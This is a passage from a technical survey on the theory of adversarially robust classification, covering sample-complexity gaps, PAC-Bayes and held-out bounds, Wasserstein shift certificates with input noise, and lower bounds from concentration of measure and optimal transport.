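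Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a fixed value of +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one labelled example can multiply the example's features by its label and use the results as the weights of a linear classifier. The noise in the weights mostly cancels over the 10,000 features, so the ordinary error is below 0.01%. But an adversary can shift every feature in the direction that hurts the classifier most, which makes the effects of the noisy weights add up. Shifting each feature by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, raises the error to about 50%.

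Averaging more examples makes the weights less noisy. Three are enough here to bring the robust error down to about 0.6%, and in general the number required grows as √r. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can succeed with far fewer examples. With fewer than a constant times √r/ln r, the expected robust error is close to one half or higher, although one example is enough for a low ordinary error.

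Both results can be true because they concern different distributions. Linear classifiers on r features have a VC dimension of about r, so the new theorem's bound on the number of examples is proportional to r, which is more than √r. Ordinary learning already needs that many for the hardest distributions. In the Gaussian model, which is easier, ordinary learning needs a single example and robust learning needs more, though far fewer than in the worst case. Robust learning can therefore take much more data than ordinary learning on a particular problem, even though the worst-case rates are equal.

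The size of the gap also depends on the type of classifier. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 removes any alteration smaller than 1 and needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this was why MNIST, whose pixels are almost all black or white, had been easier to defend than other image collections.

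On CIFAR-10, they trained a network that made almost no errors on the training photographs, even under attack. It classified 87% of test photographs correctly without an attack and 47% with one, which was the best published result in 2018. In *robust overfitting*, further adversarial training improves the results on training data but worsens them on new data. Hanneke and Shaeiri still list this among the findings that theory has to explain.

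The additional examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, divide the robust error into two parts. If a classifier mislabels some version of x, either it is wrong on x itself or its answer changes somewhere in U(x). Only the first part involves the true label, so unlabelled inputs can be used to reduce the second. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for both of the models above, the difference in test error between robust and ordinary classifiers can grow with the sample size before it begins to shrink.

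### Bounds that use the trained weights

A bound can be smaller than the VC bound if it takes into account the weights that training actually produced. One approach uses Rademacher complexity, the measure of how well a class fits random labels. Consider linear classifiers whose weight vector has length at most W, and an opponent who can change each of r features by up to ε. These changes can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which may be as large as εW√r. The complexity of the class then rises by up to

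εW√r/(2√m).

The sample size must grow in proportion to r to keep this term constant. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) studied such bounds for linear classifiers and neural networks. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) describes the bounds' dependence on the input dimension as unavoidable.

*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) derived bounds for deep networks under three attack algorithms that follow the gradient of the loss. According to *S2O* (2026), these bounds differ from an ordinary one mainly in a factor that depends on the weights and in using B + ε instead of B as the limit on the length of an input. But a bound on the error under one attack does not bound the robust error, because another attack may find perturbations that the first one misses.

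PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a *Gibbs classifier*, which draws a new classifier at random for each input. The distribution fixed in advance is the *prior* π, and the one that training produces is the *posterior* ρ. Write a for the Gibbs classifier's average error on the m training examples and b for its true error. A standard form of the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ [KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√m/δ)]/m.

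The left side is again the divergence between two biased coins, so a binary search finds the largest possible b. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 1% and δ = 5%, the limit is 1.5% if ρ equals π and 12.9% if the divergence is 1,000 nats. For one small network, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds* reports a divergence of 5,144 nats and a limit of 16.1% on ordinary error. The randomized network had a test error of 3.4%, and the original, non-random network had a test error of 1.8%.

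The same theorem holds for robust error if a and b count robust errors, and it then covers a Gibbs classifier even when the opponent knows which classifier was drawn. Most people would rather use a fixed classifier, such as the majority vote weighted by ρ. When that vote is wrong on some version of x, classifiers with at least half of the weight are wrong on it too, so the vote's robust error is at most twice that of the Gibbs classifier. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) notes that the factor of two can be far from tight when the individual classifiers are weak and their errors cancel in the vote. Robust errors can cancel completely. In the class of dimension 1, each classifier may have a large robust error while a vote among three has none, so doubling their average robust error can give a large bound for a vote whose robust error is zero.

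*On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes that most PAC-Bayes analyses still do not directly bound the majority vote's error. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) combines three PAC-Bayes bounds into one that holds for any single classifier, but it only covers error on unperturbed inputs.

Viallard and colleagues draw alterations at random instead of searching for the worst one. Their *averaged adversarial risk* is the probability that a majority vote mislabels one randomly altered input, and their *averaged-max* risk is the probability that it mislabels at least one of n randomly altered versions of an input. Since the versions of one input are not independent examples, the proof uses a PAC-Bayes theorem for dependent data. The bounds for the majority vote include the factor of two, and they were non-vacuous in the experiments.

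Both risks, however, are at most as large as the robust error, so an upper bound on either one need not be an upper bound on the robust error. If the vote is wrong on 0.1% of the versions of every input, a single random version has a 0.1% chance of being misclassified, and a hundred random versions have a 9.5% chance of including an error, but an opponent who can search will always find one. Viallard and colleagues prove that the robust error exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of randomly altered inputs and the opponent's choices. That distance is typically 1 when the random alterations are continuous and the opponent picks a single alteration for each input.

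Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) address the worst perturbation an adversary can choose in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks*. In an earlier paper, *Computing non-vacuous PAC-Bayes generalization bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, they explain that PAC-Bayes bounds often become vacuous under attack because training error rises. They therefore combine PAC-Bayes with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input so that a small perturbation can change the average output only slightly. They report non-vacuous error bounds for unseen inputs, calculated from the training data alone. The bounds apply to the randomized, smoothed network, not the original network.

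*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) gives PAC-Bayes certificates for linear regression. If an adversary can move each input by a distance of at most s, the worst perturbation increases the prediction error by exactly s times the length of the weight vector. But the certificates bound the average negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the true value is under the model. They also assume that the true values follow a linear rule with Gaussian noise, which labels of 0 and 1 do not, so they do not bound the probability of misclassification.

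### Counting robust errors on held-out inputs

When a held-out test is feasible, it gives a tighter bound than any of these methods. For a fixed classifier, each held-out input x either has a misclassified version in U(x) or does not, so the binomial bound applies to robust errors too. This bound has no term for the dimension of the class or the divergence from a prior. The same test works for a randomized classifier. At an error rate of 3.4%, as in the network with the PAC-Bayes bound of 16.1%, a test on 10,000 inputs gives a bound of 3.7%. Bounds from training data, however, leave every labelled example available for training.

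The hard part is deciding whether U(x) contains an error. A certificate for x proves that it doesn't, so counting every input without a certificate as an error gives an upper limit on the robust error. Counting only the errors that an attack finds gives no such limit, because the attack may miss some. In the running example, suppose a certification method succeeds on all but 700 of the 9,900 correctly labelled inputs. Counting those 700 and the 100 ordinary errors gives a limit of about 8.5%, even if most of the 700 are in fact safe.

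When labels are scarce, the division by Zhai and colleagues means that the ordinary error can be tested on labelled inputs and the stability of the answer on a larger unlabelled sample. If the ordinary error is at most 1.2%, and the answer can change within U(x) for at most 3% of inputs, the robust error is at most 4.2%. The unlabelled inputs, too, need certificates that the answer stays the same throughout U(x).

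## Proofs that cover shift and perturbation together

A held-out count of robust errors applies to inputs drawn from P, but after deployment an adversary may alter inputs that have already drifted to a distribution Q. Total variation distance describes some kinds of drift badly because it ignores how similar two inputs are. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, P and Q may have no photograph in common, which makes their total variation distance 1. Measuring how far inputs move avoids this problem and describes drift and deliberate alterations in the same terms.

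### Shift measured by movement

Let d(x, x′) be a distance between inputs. A *transport plan* turns P into Q by pairing each input from P with one from Q. The *Wasserstein distance* W(P, Q) is the smallest average distance between paired inputs that any plan can achieve. Chen and Xia's bound used a similar pairing, but in this section, except where stated, a plan may pair only inputs with the same true label. If no such plan exists, W is infinite.

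In the example of odd and even numbers, the total variation distance is 1. If one threshold rule labels both kinds of number, moving each even number down by 0.001 turns P into Q, so W is 0.001. But if the rule reverses on odd numbers, 70% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs should be flagged. No plan can then keep the labels, so W is infinite. W is finite only if the class frequencies stay the same, which excludes label shift.

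Unlabelled samples can be used to estimate the Wasserstein distance between the input distributions, but the estimate is poor in high dimension. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that the sampling error shrinks only as n^(−1/k) for n samples with k features, when k is above 2. With 10,000 samples, that factor is 0.4 for ten features and 0.997 for the 3,072 brightness values of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

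### Perturbation as a kind of shift

Let U(x) be the set of inputs within distance r of x. The robust error then equals the largest error under any distribution Q obtained from P by moving each input at most r and keeping its label.

Moving x within U(x) can cause an error only if U(x) contains a misclassified input, so no such Q has an error above the robust error. Moving each x whose U(x) contains a misclassified input to one such input, and leaving the other inputs where they are, gives a Q whose error equals the robust error.

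The second half needs a rule that picks one version for each x, and the rule must be regular enough for the resulting Q to have well-defined probabilities. Any rule works if the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for digital photographs. For continuous inputs, a standard selection theorem guarantees that a suitable rule exists if the inputs form a complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space, and the set of inputs the classifier gives each label is Borel.

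A bound on the robust error therefore also bounds the error under natural drift, provided that the drift moves no input further than r and does not change the labels.

### A budget on average movement

The condition W(P, Q) ≤ ε limits only the average movement. It allows every shift that moves each input by at most ε, and also shifts that move a few inputs a long way. An adversary under this constraint would move the correctly classified inputs that are closest to an error.

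In the running example, where the error under P is at most 1.2%, let ε be 0.05. If every correctly classified input lies at distance 1 from the nearest error, the opponent can move 5% of the inputs that far, and the limit is 6.2%. Suppose instead that 10% of inputs lie at distance 0.2 and the other correct ones at distance 1. Moving that 10% uses 0.02 of ε, and the remaining 0.03 is enough to move another 3% of inputs by distance 1, so the limit is 1.2% + 10% + 3% = 14.2%. If 0.05 capped each input's movement instead of the average, the limit would stay at 1.2% in both cases.

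The general formula uses the distance D from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently from the input's true label, so D is zero for an input that is already misclassified. For every λ ≥ 0,

R_Q ≤ λε + (average over P of max(0, 1 − λD)).

To prove the formula, suppose the plan moves x to x′. If x′ is misclassified, x moved at least D, so λd(x, x′) + max(0, 1 − λD) is at least 1. If x′ is classified correctly, the sum is at least 0. In both cases the sum is at least the error count, so averaging over the plan gives the formula. Setting λ = 1 reproduces the 6.2% and the 14.2%.

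The formula gives a limit of 100% if every correctly classified input lies within 0.05 of a misclassified one. Adversarial attacks succeed against ordinary neural networks because most inputs lie very close to misclassified ones, so a useful limit usually requires changing the classifier.

### Adding noise to the input

In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) changed the classifier by adding random noise to each input before classifying it. The conference version is *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023). The method works with any underlying network, whereas earlier Wasserstein bounds needed a limit on how fast the network's output changes with its input, and this limit can be enormous for deep networks.

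The proof starts with two inputs x and x′ that have the same true label. Noise turns each of them into a probability distribution, and the chance of an error differs between them by at most the total variation distance between those two distributions. Suppose this distance is at most ψ(d(x, x′)), where ψ is an increasing function that is *concave*, meaning that it never gets steeper. The difference between R_P and R_Q is then at most the average of ψ over the pairs in the best transport plan. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

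R_Q ≤ R_P + ψ(ε).

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each feature, ψ(ε) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −ε/(2σ) and ε/(2σ). Suppose the noisy version of the running example still has an error of at most 1.2% under P. With ε = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the added term is 4.0 percentage points and the limit is 5.2%. Halving σ roughly doubles the added term to 8.0 points and raises the limit to 9.2%. But noise usually raises R_P, so the tester has to measure R_P again with the noise included, using the binomial bound as before.

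This limit applies to a classifier that draws fresh noise once for each input, so its answer to the same input may vary between draws. Randomized smoothing, covered in the section on certificates, stabilises the answer by taking a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

Kumar and colleagues mainly used distances other than the one between pixel values. For colour changes, they multiplied the red, green and blue channels by powers of two and defined the distance as the length of the vector of exponents, so doubling only the red values moves an image by 1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10 in the exponents, an average movement of 1 adds 4 percentage points to the error bound, whereas it would add 47 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

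Some kinds of noise remove the dependence on distance. If the classifier rotates the hue of each picture by a uniformly random angle, any earlier rotation makes no difference to the result, so ψ is zero. Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.9% on CIFAR-10 under hue shifts of any size. They also certified 87.1% under any colour shift of the kind described, by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and discarding the other two.

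Calculating the certificates from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds per model. The binomial bound assumes independent draws, but CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs, so some samples must repeat a photograph. Allowing for only 10,000 independent photographs would lower the 87.9% by about 0.7 percentage points.

In another experiment, they recoloured the photographs at random and found that an unprotected network's accuracy was often lower than the accuracy certified for the noisy classifier. They point out that an attacker searching for the worst recolouring could reduce the unprotected network's accuracy further.

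They also tested deliberate attacks, measuring changes by ordinary pixel distance. An attack that changes photographs by 0.05 on average is a shift with W at most 0.05. Their attacker first found a small successful alteration for each photograph, then used only the alterations below a chosen size, so it changed only the photographs that were easiest to attack. The certified accuracy of the noisy classifier was again well above the measured accuracy of an unprotected one.

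The theorem also applies when the training data are altered and the test data are not. Some people protect published photographs by adding small perturbations that make them useless for training. A network trained on such photographs does well on others altered in the same way but badly on ordinary ones. If the average perturbation is at most ε, however, a noisy classifier's error on ordinary photographs exceeds its error on held-out altered ones by at most ψ(ε). To test this, Kumar and colleagues had to modify the existing perturbation method, which optimised all the perturbations together, so that the held-out photographs were not independent of the training ones.

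*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves a learning guarantee for random perturbations. For each input, an adversary picks one of at most k noise distributions, and the perturbed input is drawn at random from it. A learner that must choose from a class of finite VC dimension can succeed with a number of examples that grows only logarithmically with k. The theorem covers perturbation but not distribution shift, because the original inputs still come from P.

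### The average distance to an error

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked whether a classifier trained on computer-generated pictures would be robust on real ones. They defined the *average robustness* of a classifier as the average of D, the distance from an input to the nearest error. Write A_P and A_Q for its values under P and Q. If the class frequencies are equal, then for every classifier

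|A_P − A_Q| ≤ W(P, Q),

where the plan again keeps the labels.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If the plan pairs x with x′, the error nearest x′ is at most d(x, x′) + D(x′) away from x, so D(x) ≤ d(x, x′) + D(x′). Averaging over the pairs gives A_P ≤ W + A_Q, and exchanging P and Q gives A_Q ≤ W + A_P.

No smaller bound holds for every Q. For any P, any classifier and any ε up to A_P, Sehwag and colleagues construct a Q with W(P, Q) = ε and A_Q = A_P − ε by moving every input the same fraction of the way towards its nearest error. They note that a learning algorithm might still do better on average than this worst case for a fixed classifier.

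Average robustness is not an error probability. A classifier with every input at distance 0.5 from an error has the same average robustness as one that is wrong on half of its inputs and has the rest at distance 1. The theorem limits the error only if we also know the largest value M that D can take anywhere. Since D is zero at every error, A_Q is at most M(1 − R_Q), and so

R_Q ≤ 1 − (A_P − ε)/M.

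With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 6.2% in the first version of the running example, where A_P is 0.988, and 14.2% in the second, where A_P is 0.908. Both match the earlier figures. With M = 2, the first limit would be 53%, so the average distance is informative only if it is close to the largest distance.

Sehwag and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated distributions whose Wasserstein distance was known. They modeled ten classes as 128-dimensional Gaussians and changed their means and covariances. The change in average robustness stayed below the bound.

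### Training against the worst nearby distribution

*Distributionally robust optimization* uses the budget, a Wasserstein distance r, during training. It picks the classifier with the smallest worst-case average loss over all distributions within r of the training sample, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the sample itself. A related method, *robust satisficing*, sets a tolerable loss instead of a radius. Among classifiers whose training loss is within that tolerance, it picks the one whose average loss grows most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training sample.

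Li and colleagues compared the three methods in August 2026. They assumed a bounded loss that changes by at most L per unit of distance, and their W doesn't require labels to stay fixed. Write J for the lowest expected loss that any decision achieves under P. Apart from sampling error, their bounds on the expected loss under Q come to:

- ordinary training: J + L × W;
- distributionally robust training: J + L × max(0, W − r) + G(r), where G(r) is the most that a shift of size r can add to the loss of the best decision for P;
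- robust satisficing: J + κ × W + τ, where τ is the extra training loss tolerated and κ, which is at most L, is the growth rate it achieves.

The sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/2), because the proofs never estimate W from data.

The bound for robust training improves on the ordinary one only if G(r) is smaller than both L × r and L × W. Li and colleagues give an example in which it never improves. A decision c between 0 and 1 has loss |1 − cz|, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training and robust training with any radius below 1 both pick c = 1, which has a loss of 2 if z is 3 in use. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 picks c = 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2 at z = 3 but 0.6 if z stays at 1.

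Their experiments concerned stock ordering, not classification. In a simulated shop with two products, they tuned each method using the true size of the shift in demand but not its direction. Over 500 random directions, robust training generally had a lower loss than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. In a network of ten shops, they knew the direction and guessed the size. Satisficing did better than robust training when the guess was much too small. When the guess was too large and early orders were cheap, robust training ordered far too much stock and cost substantially more than ordinary training.

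Like Chen and Xia's bound, these theorems apply to a continuous score rather than a count of errors, so converting them into a limit on the error probability doubles the bound.

### Adding a shift budget to the robust error

A proof can also cover shift and perturbation together without measuring how far the drift moves inputs. Let E be the event that some member of U(x) is misclassified. The robust error is P(E) under P and Q(E) under Q. The bounds on how much an event's probability can change between P and Q therefore apply to the robust error just as they did to the ordinary error.

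In the previous section, certificates limited the robust error of the running example to 8.5%. Adding a shift budget gives these limits on the robust error under Q:

| Shift budget | Limit on robust error, from 8.5% |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance 0.1 | 18.5% |
| Hellinger distance 0.1 | 17.9% |
| KL(Q‖P) of 0.1 nats | 23.3% |
| Largest ratio B = 5 | 42.5% |

These budgets apply to the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so they allow some concept shift and some change in class frequencies. The adversary may then replace each input x drawn from the shifted distribution with any point in U(x).

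If the drift has a movement budget instead, the opponent's reach r shortens every distance to an error by at most r. Suppose inputs drift by 0.05 on average and the opponent can then move each one by up to 0.1. In the first version of the running example, errors are effectively at distance 0.9, which raises the limit from 6.2% to 6.8%. In the second version, the limit rises from 14.2% to 15.6%.

An operator can also allow for a small share of completely new traffic. If 5% of inputs may come from anywhere and the rest drift by at most 0.05 on average, the limit on ordinary error in the first version is 0.95 × 6.2% + 5%, or 10.9%.

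### Robust accuracy on shifted images

Sehwag and colleagues measured how well robustness carries over from synthetic to real images. They adversarially trained the same type of network on a million synthetic images from each of seven image generators, then attacked the networks on real CIFAR-10 test photographs, changing each brightness value by up to 8 levels out of 255. They also trained networks without attacks to compare ordinary accuracy.

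| Generator | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Mean pixel distance to nearest real image | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 94.8% | 9.34 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 91.2% | 9.42 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 92.3% | 10.10 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 92.7% | 8.96 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 87.4% | 9.84 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 84.9% | 9.72 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 86.7% | 9.73 | 1.55 |

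Robust accuracy varied by about 21 percentage points between generators, and ordinary accuracy by about 10. So a network that still does well on ordinary images after a shift may have lost much more robust accuracy than ordinary accuracy. The table compares the shifts with one another but doesn't give the fall in accuracy from synthetic to real test images. Because attacks can miss errors, the true robust accuracies may be lower than the measured ones.

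Adversarial training on the 50,000 real training photographs gave a robust accuracy of 48.7%, lower than adversarial training on a million DDPM images gave. In this case the larger sample more than made up for the shift. Yet a second network could distinguish DDPM images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.97 or more. A bound based on that distance would be almost vacuous, even though the ordinary network classified 94.8% of real photographs correctly.

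The last column of the table, ARC, measures how well a classifier can tell synthetic images from real ones when an attacker may alter both. Sehwag and colleagues trained a classifier at each size of alteration and plotted accuracy against size. ARC is the area between that curve and 50%. They proved that W is at least four times the ARC of the best possible classifier, so ARC can reveal a large shift but can't show that a shift is small. ARC ranked the seven generators in exactly the order of their robust accuracy. It matched the order of ordinary accuracy less well, since E2GAN came second despite a large ARC.

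### Whether distance tracks meaning

All the bounds based on movement assume that moving an input a short distance keeps its true label, and they are more useful if harmless changes move it only a short distance. The experiment with generators gives mixed evidence about pixel distance. The average distance from a synthetic image to the nearest real one did not predict robust accuracy, since E2GAN had the smallest average but only the fourth-best result. This average does not account for real images that no synthetic image resembles, whereas ARC, which also uses pixel distance, compares the whole distributions.

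For single images, pixel distance can be a poor measure of change in meaning. With brightness values between 0 and 1, raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Turning a three-by-three-pixel patch from black to white moves it only 5.2, though the patch may hide the one detail that determines the label. Counting changed words has the same problem for text. Adding "not" to "I authorised this payment" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word.

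Kumar and colleagues chose their colour distance because a recoloured photograph can be far from the original in pixel distance and still show the same thing. But a blurred photograph is infinitely far from the original in colour distance, so the certificate doesn't cover blur. They acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes in appearance, and suggest learning the transformations from data.

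If moving the inputs changes the true label of a share s of them, adding s to the bound makes it valid again. With s = 2%, the 6.2% in the running example becomes 8.2%. But estimating s, like estimating the joint error λ, requires true labels for inputs from Q.

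## Proofs of unavoidable error

A valid upper bound on a classifier's error cannot be smaller than the error itself, so if every classifier has a robust error of at least 10% on some problem, no theorem, certificate or held-out test can correctly give an upper bound of 9%. In the example of odd and even numbers, the error was unavoidable because the learner didn't know the test labels. Some errors are unavoidable even for someone who knows the distribution and the true labels and has unlimited computing time.

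### Errors close to most inputs

In high dimensions, a region of small probability can lie close to almost every input. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. The standard example has n independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let E be the set of inputs that a classifier mislabels, and let E_r be the set of inputs within Euclidean distance r of E. An opponent who can move each input by up to r can cause an error exactly when the input is in E_r, so the robust error is the probability of E_r.

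According to the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*, which dates from the 1970s, no set of a given probability expands more slowly than a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The expansion of a half-space is easy to calculate. The inputs whose first feature is below −2.26 have a total probability of 1.2%, and adding everything within distance r moves the boundary to −2.26 + r. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, every set E of probability p therefore satisfies

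P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r).

For p = 1.2%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.26. The right side is therefore Φ(0), or one half, at r = 2.26, and 99% at r = 4.58. The formula does not depend on the number of features n, but a typical input has length about √n, which is 100 for 10,000 features. With that many features, an opponent can make any classifier with a 1.2% error fail on half of all inputs by moving them 2.3% of their length. Reducing the error to one in a million only increases the distance needed from 2.26 to 4.75.

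This also limits what certificates can prove. In the running example, certificates gave an upper bound of 8.5% on the robust error. For Gaussian inputs and a classifier with 1.2% error, that bound cannot be correct if r is above 0.89.

Random noise rarely reveals these nearby errors. In 10,000 dimensions, a step of length 2.26 in a random direction typically moves an input only about 0.02 towards a given flat boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For the median pair, a small attack succeeded on 90% of test photographs. They also tried 2,000 random alterations of each vulnerable photograph, up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack they had found. The networks misclassified at least one altered version of only 0.2% of these photographs.

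Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to other distributions and distances. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie further than b from a set of probability at least one half. If a classifier's error is greater than α(b), its robust error at distance b is above one half.

To prove this, suppose the robust error is at most one half. Then the set S of inputs further than b from every error has probability at least one half, so all but a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of S. The errors have probability greater than α(b), so at least one lies within b of a point in S. This contradicts the definition of S.

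For n independent features of any kind, with distance measured by the number of features changed, α(b) is at most 2e^(−b²/n). With 10,000 features and an error of 1.2%, changing 227 features is enough to raise the robust error to 50%. The exact number is smaller for independent fair coin tosses. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that changing about 1.17√n bits, or 117 out of 10,000, raises an error of 1% to 50%. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find such changes in polynomial time unless the initial error is negligible.

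### Changed predictions and smooth generators

These theorems don't apply to a perfect classifier, which has no error region to expand. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead bounds how far an input must move to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier divides Gaussian inputs into two equally likely classes. By the isoperimetric inequality, the inputs within distance r of one class, including the class itself, have probability at least Φ(r). Subtracting the class's own probability of ½ leaves at least Φ(r) − ½ in the other class. Counting both classes, a move of at most r can change the prediction for at least 2Φ(r) − 1 of all inputs, which is 95% at r = 2.

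A *generative model* can turn a list of Gaussian numbers into a realistic picture, even though the picture's pixels are not Gaussian. If the model stretches distances by at most a factor of L, moving its input by 2 moves the picture by at most 2L. Fawzi and colleagues showed that 2L is a small fraction of a typical picture's length when the model is smooth and uses many input numbers. The same alteration can often fool two classifiers that usually agree, so keeping a classifier secret may offer little protection. With ten equally common classes and classifiers that disagree on 2% of pictures, a movement of at most 2L changes both classifiers' predictions for at least 79% of pictures.

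They tested the limit with a model that generates pictures from 100 numbers. On CIFAR-10, the limit implied that for at least a quarter of the pictures, a change of at most 10% of a typical picture's length as a vector is enough to alter any classifier's prediction. For an adversarially trained network, a change of only 0.2% was enough for a quarter of the pictures. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, the limit was 36% and the figure for the most accurate network was 1.4%. The theorem therefore allowed for much more robust networks than these.

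The theorem also applies to the labels that people give. If small changes rarely alter what people see in a photograph, a smooth model with many Gaussian inputs cannot describe natural photographs accurately, as Fawzi and colleagues point out. The proof's assumption about photographs might therefore be false, in which case the proof would not apply to them.

### Measuring concentration in images

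A distribution without concentration is easy to construct. Suppose 1.2% of inputs form a cluster far from all the others, and the classifier is wrong on exactly that cluster. A small perturbation cannot move any other input into the cluster, so the robust error stays at 1.2%.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for similarly isolated regions in image collections. Their algorithm covers dense clusters of images with boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. It adjusts the boxes so that this region contains at least a chosen share of the images but expands as little as possible. Apart from sampling error, each result is an upper limit on the robust error that concentration alone makes unavoidable, since a better search may find a region that expands less.

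Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead. They first tried both methods on simulated Gaussian data with 784 features, where the exact answer is known. For a region of probability 5% and changes of up to 1 in every feature, the smallest possible expansion is 26.0%. The half-space search found 26.4%, while the box search found 89.8%. The half-space results for images were also much lower:

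| Images | Largest change per pixel value | Smallest error allowed | Robust error, box search | Robust error, half-space search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5% | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Trained networks did much worse on CIFAR-10. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues compared their results with an adversarially trained network that had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 53.0% at a perturbation size of 8/255. The box search found a region of about the same size as the ordinary error, 14.2%, that expanded to 29.2%, about 24 percentage points below the network's robust error. Sehwag and colleagues' best network, from 2021, still had a robust error of at least 46.9% at the same perturbation size.

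On MNIST, the box search seemed to show that a trained network was already near the limit, with an error of 8.3% for the region and 10.7% for the network. The half-space search removed most of this apparent minimum error. For Euclidean changes of up to 1.5, even the older approach found a region that expanded only from 1.1% to 2.1%, while a leading network of the time had a robust error of 20%.

Concentration of the images therefore doesn't explain the errors of these networks. But the searches don't show that anyone can train a classifier with a robust error of 6.3%. They construct a hypothetical classifier by reversing the true labels inside a half-space, which requires knowing the true labels everywhere else. The searches also don't account for which images are hard to label. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) restricts the search to regions where labels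 are sufficiently uncertain, because trained networks tend to make their errors there. This restriction can only raise the minimum error the search finds, so the lower bound for realistic classifiers may be higher.

### Pairs of inputs that an opponent can make identical

Another lower bound on error under perturbation applies even if the ordinary error is zero. It arises when two inputs with different labels can be perturbed into the same input, because no classifier can label that input correctly for both.

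Suppose that, among 100 inputs from each of two classes, six pairs with no input in common can be confused in this way. Every classifier then makes at least six robust errors on the 200 inputs, so its robust error is at least 3%. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that when the classifier may be any function, the minimum number of robust errors is exactly the largest possible number of such pairs.

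For a finite set of inputs, the proof uses a classical theorem about matching. If the largest set of non-overlapping confusable pairs contains six pairs, then some six inputs include at least one member of every confusable pair. A classifier can disregard those six and correctly label every permitted alteration of the remaining inputs, because no two of them with different labels share an alteration. It therefore makes at most six robust errors, which equals the lower bound.

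For general distributions with two equally common classes, a transport plan replaces the list of pairs. It pairs inputs from one class with inputs from the other to minimize C, the share of pairs the opponent cannot confuse. The minimum robust error is then (1 − C)/2.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two Gaussian classes exactly. If each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and the centres are 4.51 apart, the best classifier puts a flat boundary halfway between them and has an error of 1.2%. An opponent who can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of 1 can shift both classes towards the boundary, which raises the minimum robust error to 1 − Φ(2.26 − 1), or 10.4%. At a distance of 2.26, the opponent can make the classes coincide, and the minimum rises to 50%. In the agnostic bound for binomial bagging, R* would therefore be at least 10.4% at the first distance and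 50% at the second, regardless of the amount of training data.

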